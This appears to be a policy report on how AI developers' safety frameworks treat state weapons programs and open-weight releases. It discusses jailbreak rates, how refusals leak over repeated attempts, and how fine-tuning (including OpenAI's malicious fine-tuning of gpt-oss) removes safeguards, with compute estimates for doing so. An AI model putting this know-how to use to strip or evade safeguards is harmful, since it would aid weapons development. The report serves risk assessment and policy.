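The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a safety framework in July 2025. They assess a risk by looking at where the model will run, where the threat comes from and what the model can do. A state weapons program could fit this scheme, but the framework sets no separate threshold for one.

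Of the American developers, only Anthropic and Meta mention states when they describe whose misuse they guard against. Anthropic's recommendations cover users backed by top-tier states, as the first section described. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, is based on attack scenarios that involve both state and non-state attackers, and it separates high-skill from low-skill ones.

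| Developer | Does a threshold count state programs? | Does it separate allies from adversaries? | Does open release change the test or the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes: "both state and non-state actors" | No | Yes: testers assume attackers can change the model "through continued training" |
| OpenAI | Not by name: novices and experts | No | Yes: in 2025 it fine-tuned its own open model to be "as capable as possible" at harm |
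| Google DeepMind | Partly: "low to medium resourced actors" | No | It warns that people who get the weights can remove safeguards, but sets no separate threshold |
| Amazon | No: "non-subject matter expert" | No | No separate test |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Not separately | No | The setting in which a model will run is part of the assessment |
| Anthropic | Yes: "including those backed by top-tier states" | No | It publishes no weights of its Claude models, but its recommendations cover theft |

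None of the six frameworks distinguishes allies from adversaries, so any threshold that covers states is formally neutral between them. It may be less neutral in practice, because testers have to imagine a particular attacker with a particular laboratory. Meta keeps the details of its scenarios private for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them features an allied government. Meta also says that studying some catastrophic risks "will necessarily include working with government officials". Because Meta is a Californian company, these will mostly be American officials, who are likely to think of adversaries first.

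Some developers favour certain users by giving them more access. xAI, for example, may reserve its models' full functions for government agencies. Meta would consider giving defenders, such as large software companies, special access to a model with strong cyber abilities. It also sees benefits in letting trusted scientists use a model's chemical and biological abilities with fewer restrictions. Each of these arrangements depends on keeping the weights private.

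Meta's leaders have preferences between countries too. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg says he wants "the US and its allies" to lead in open-source AI. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reproduces the passage. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg also calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". His preference concerns whose models the world will use, and Meta has not written it into its thresholds.

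### Meta's thresholds

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities a model would need to contribute to them. It lists three for chemical and biological weapons:

1. Small groups with low or moderate skill make known weapons of medium impact.
2. A well-resourced group of highly skilled people makes a high-impact weapon comparable to known ones.
3. A group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a biological agent with significant new capabilities.

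Meta doesn't name state programs in this list, but they fit the second and third outcomes.

An outcome counts only if it is "net new", meaning that the attacker could not achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. The second outcome is therefore more relevant to new programs than to established ones. A model that helps a government produce a known agent for the first time brings about something new, but the same model might only save some money for a laboratory that has known how to make the agent for decades. The third outcome can apply to both kinds of program, because nobody has the new agent yet.

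Meta uses two different baselines. Its net-new test assumes a world without general-purpose AI, so it measures all the help a model gives. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", which measures only marginal uplift. Testers who relied on such studies alone could approve a series of small steps like the one in the last section.

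Meta's thresholds do not cover nuclear weapons. Meta lists them as a subject for further research, on the grounds that the main obstacle is getting materials, not expert information. That is less true of the states that gained most in the earlier nuclear examples, which have the industry but no design experience. Several of these states are American allies, so Meta has left out the field in which counting allies would probably matter most.

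The second version of Meta's framework is stricter than the first in its test for risk but more lenient in the consequences. In the first version, from February 2025, the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Now it is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, a threshold that more models will reach. For high-risk models, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations". In both cases, safeguards must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release. Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the decision.

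Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises the same standards for open, hosted and closed models, though open-weight models must meet them under a harder test. With a hosted model, testers assume that an attacker can only send prompts and look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that keep the model from refusing a request. With open weights, they assume that the attacker can also train the model further. Meta therefore promises to train the model on the dangerous subject itself before releasing it, to estimate the most an attacker could get it to do.

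Testers may also consider practical barriers, such as the cost of an attack or the need for computers, restricted materials and a laboratory. These barriers could justify a low rating for a model that only amateurs would misuse. But a government program already has many of these resources, so testers would have to assess it separately, which the framework does not require.

### Risk before and after safeguards

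Meta rates each model twice, first without its safeguards and then as customers will use it. In April 2026, it released Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, testers rated the model "high risk" without safeguards because they could not rule out that it would materially help with chemical or biological attacks. With safeguards, they rated it "moderate or lower".

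Three kinds of safeguard accounted for the difference. Meta trained and equipped the system to refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods for signs that they were preparing an attack. In tests of the whole system on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, 98% of responses were refusals or otherwise safe. An outside team found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

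Monitoring matters because refusals alone leak. Suppose each dangerous request had an independent 2% chance of getting through. Someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still raise the chance of an unsafe answer. A provider that hosts a model can notice dozens of refusals on one account and close the account. Meta's example minimum for BioTIER is much lower than 98%. It requires safe answers to at least 80% of ordinary questions and at least 40% of those that use typical attack techniques. The 40% minimum might be enough for a provider that monitors its users, but it would offer little protection when a model runs on someone else's computer.

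Published weights come without the provider's monitoring, and users can train the refusals away. In the notation of the earlier examples, let u be the months a model would save a weapons program if it answered everything, and k the share of that help which safeguards prevent. The program then saves

u × (1 − k).

If a model without safeguards would save a state's weapons program 10 months, and a host's safeguards prevent 90% of that help, the program saves 1 month, which is within the 6-month limit. If the developer publishes the weights and the program's engineers remove the safeguards, the program saves all 10 months. For a state with competent engineers, the rating before safeguards is therefore the better guide to how much an open release would help. Safeguards that change what the model knows, such as data filtering, are a partial exception, because undoing them takes more work.

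On this reasoning, Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release in April, and Meta kept the weights private. Yet publishing them might have added little to what attackers could already download. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that represent the hardest steps of an attack. One open model scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological tasks (56.3% to 50.0%), lower on the chemical tasks (53.3% to 66.7%), and the same on the operational tasks (92%). The other two were far behind. Meta still rated Muse Spark "high risk", even though a comparable open model existed.

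Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives the successor the same "high" rating before safeguards for the first two outcomes in the list above. The second concerns well-resourced experts, so Meta had in effect judged that the model without safeguards could substantially help a group much like a small state program. Testers could also no longer rule out a "high" rating for cyberattacks. Refusals had improved greatly, with the success rate of one set of jailbreak attacks falling from 25.2% to 0.5%. Better refusals help a hosted service but do not stop someone who can retrain the model.

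For the July report, Meta also tested a version of the model that had never been trained to refuse. That version is close to what a state would have after stripping the safeguards from published weights, but it doesn't reflect any further training the state might do.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open release in August with Muse Glimmer. It trained the smaller model partly on Muse Spark's answers but rated it "moderate or lower". Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 49.7% for Muse Spark and 52.0% for Muse Spark 1.1. This gap is compatible with different ratings.

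A model as small as Muse Glimmer may not count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's framework. The term covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models available. It also covers any model likely to match one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. A company could therefore publish many models just below these thresholds without having to apply the framework to any of them.

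Meta announced at the same time that it would publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that the weights would follow within a few weeks. They appeared on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives two grounds for the release. The model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, and it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". That framework is the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which is newer than the April policy. The announcement doesn't give the model's rating before safeguards. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says that a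 full evaluation report will be available soon.

That rating matters most because version 1.1 had been rated "high" only three months earlier. Version 1.2 might know less about dangerous biology, although newer models usually know more. The extra training might resist tampering better than earlier methods. The new framework might have different thresholds, or give more weight to the strong Chinese models released since April. Any of these could justify the release, but their implications for weapons programs differ. A new program would gain little if Meta had removed the knowledge, but if Meta had decided that its own model added little to what Chinese models already offered, the program would gain whatever the best of those Chinese models could provide.

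Extra safety training is the weakest of these grounds because fine-tuning can often undo it cheaply, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. Meta and PyTorch supplied fine-tuning tools on the day of release.

Nor is hardware much of an obstacle. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token, and Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. By the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning takes

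816 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 13,000 gigabytes,

or about twelve eight-chip servers. Those 96 chips are about an eighth of the computing power that a foreign data centre can rent to a Chinese company under the American rule of November 2026.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It expected people to try to remove the models' safeguards, so it did this itself before the release. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

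The researchers, led by Eric Wallace, first trained the larger model to stop refusing. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web to work on them. For cybersecurity, they let it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

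OpenAI compared the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with closed and open models. The main closed comparison was its own o3, which it had placed below its "High" threshold, and gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology, but not by enough to change the level of capability already publicly available. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish gpt-oss.

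The total help from gpt-oss appears to have been below the threshold, since the model fell short of o3. Its marginal uplift also appears to have been small, because it performed close to other open models.

The margin below the threshold was thin, however. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, a hosted model that it treated as "High" in biology and protected with filters and monitoring. OpenAI thus applied much the same rule as Meta did in April 2026, publishing only the model it judged safe without safeguards.

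Others have since taken up the idea. Meta's April 2026 framework requires similar training on dangerous subjects before an open release. In October 2026 AISI tested filtering training data as a safeguard for open protein models, which are small specialised models for biological research. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last when researchers fine-tuned the models. This matters because, as AISI points out, some developers have cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

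### What fine-tuning tests miss about a state

OpenAI's test was demanding in that its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss with their own training methods and computers, which are better than those of most governments. A small country's program might not be able to fine-tune the model as well, so the test could overstate the danger from such a program.

In other respects the test understates what a state could do. The "High" threshold concerns novices, so a model can fall short of it and still be very useful to professionals. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers experts, but only where a model helps them create highly dangerous new threats. A model that saved an experienced team a year of work on a known weapon could meet neither threshold.

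Professionals can also get more out of an unreliable model. Suppose it solves a difficult laboratory problem correctly 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A novice with ten answers from a model has no good way to choose between them, but a state laboratory can discard the implausible ones and test the rest. Meta already allows for repeated attempts in its cyber tests, giving a model ten tries at each challenge, because it is immediately clear on a computer whether an attack has worked. Testing an answer in biology requires a laboratory, which a state program has.

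The same laboratory could also improve the training. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for doing well on tasks its researchers had collected. A weapons program could reward a model for suggestions that worked in real experiments and train it on secret records of earlier experiments. Because experiments are slow, they would give far fewer examples than a computer-graded test, but the examples would address the exact problem the program wanted to solve.

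A test before release also measures a model's risk at only one moment. People can still download gpt-oss, and since August 2025 they have gained better fine-tuning methods, better software for running models as agents, and stronger models to combine it with. Meta's testers try to account for the tools available at the time, and may also study how a model could work with others, but they cannot test with tools that do not exist yet. If a test the following year gave a worse result, the developer could not recall the weights people had already downloaded.

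A government could supply some of what companies lack. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test its models for nuclear risks. Such an agency has secret data and experienced weapons scientists, so it is well placed to measure how much a model would help a mature program like its own. To estimate the gain to a new program in a hostile country, its scientists would have to imitate a team with less experience, fewer records and worse equipment. The estimate would depend on the quality of their intelligence about that team.
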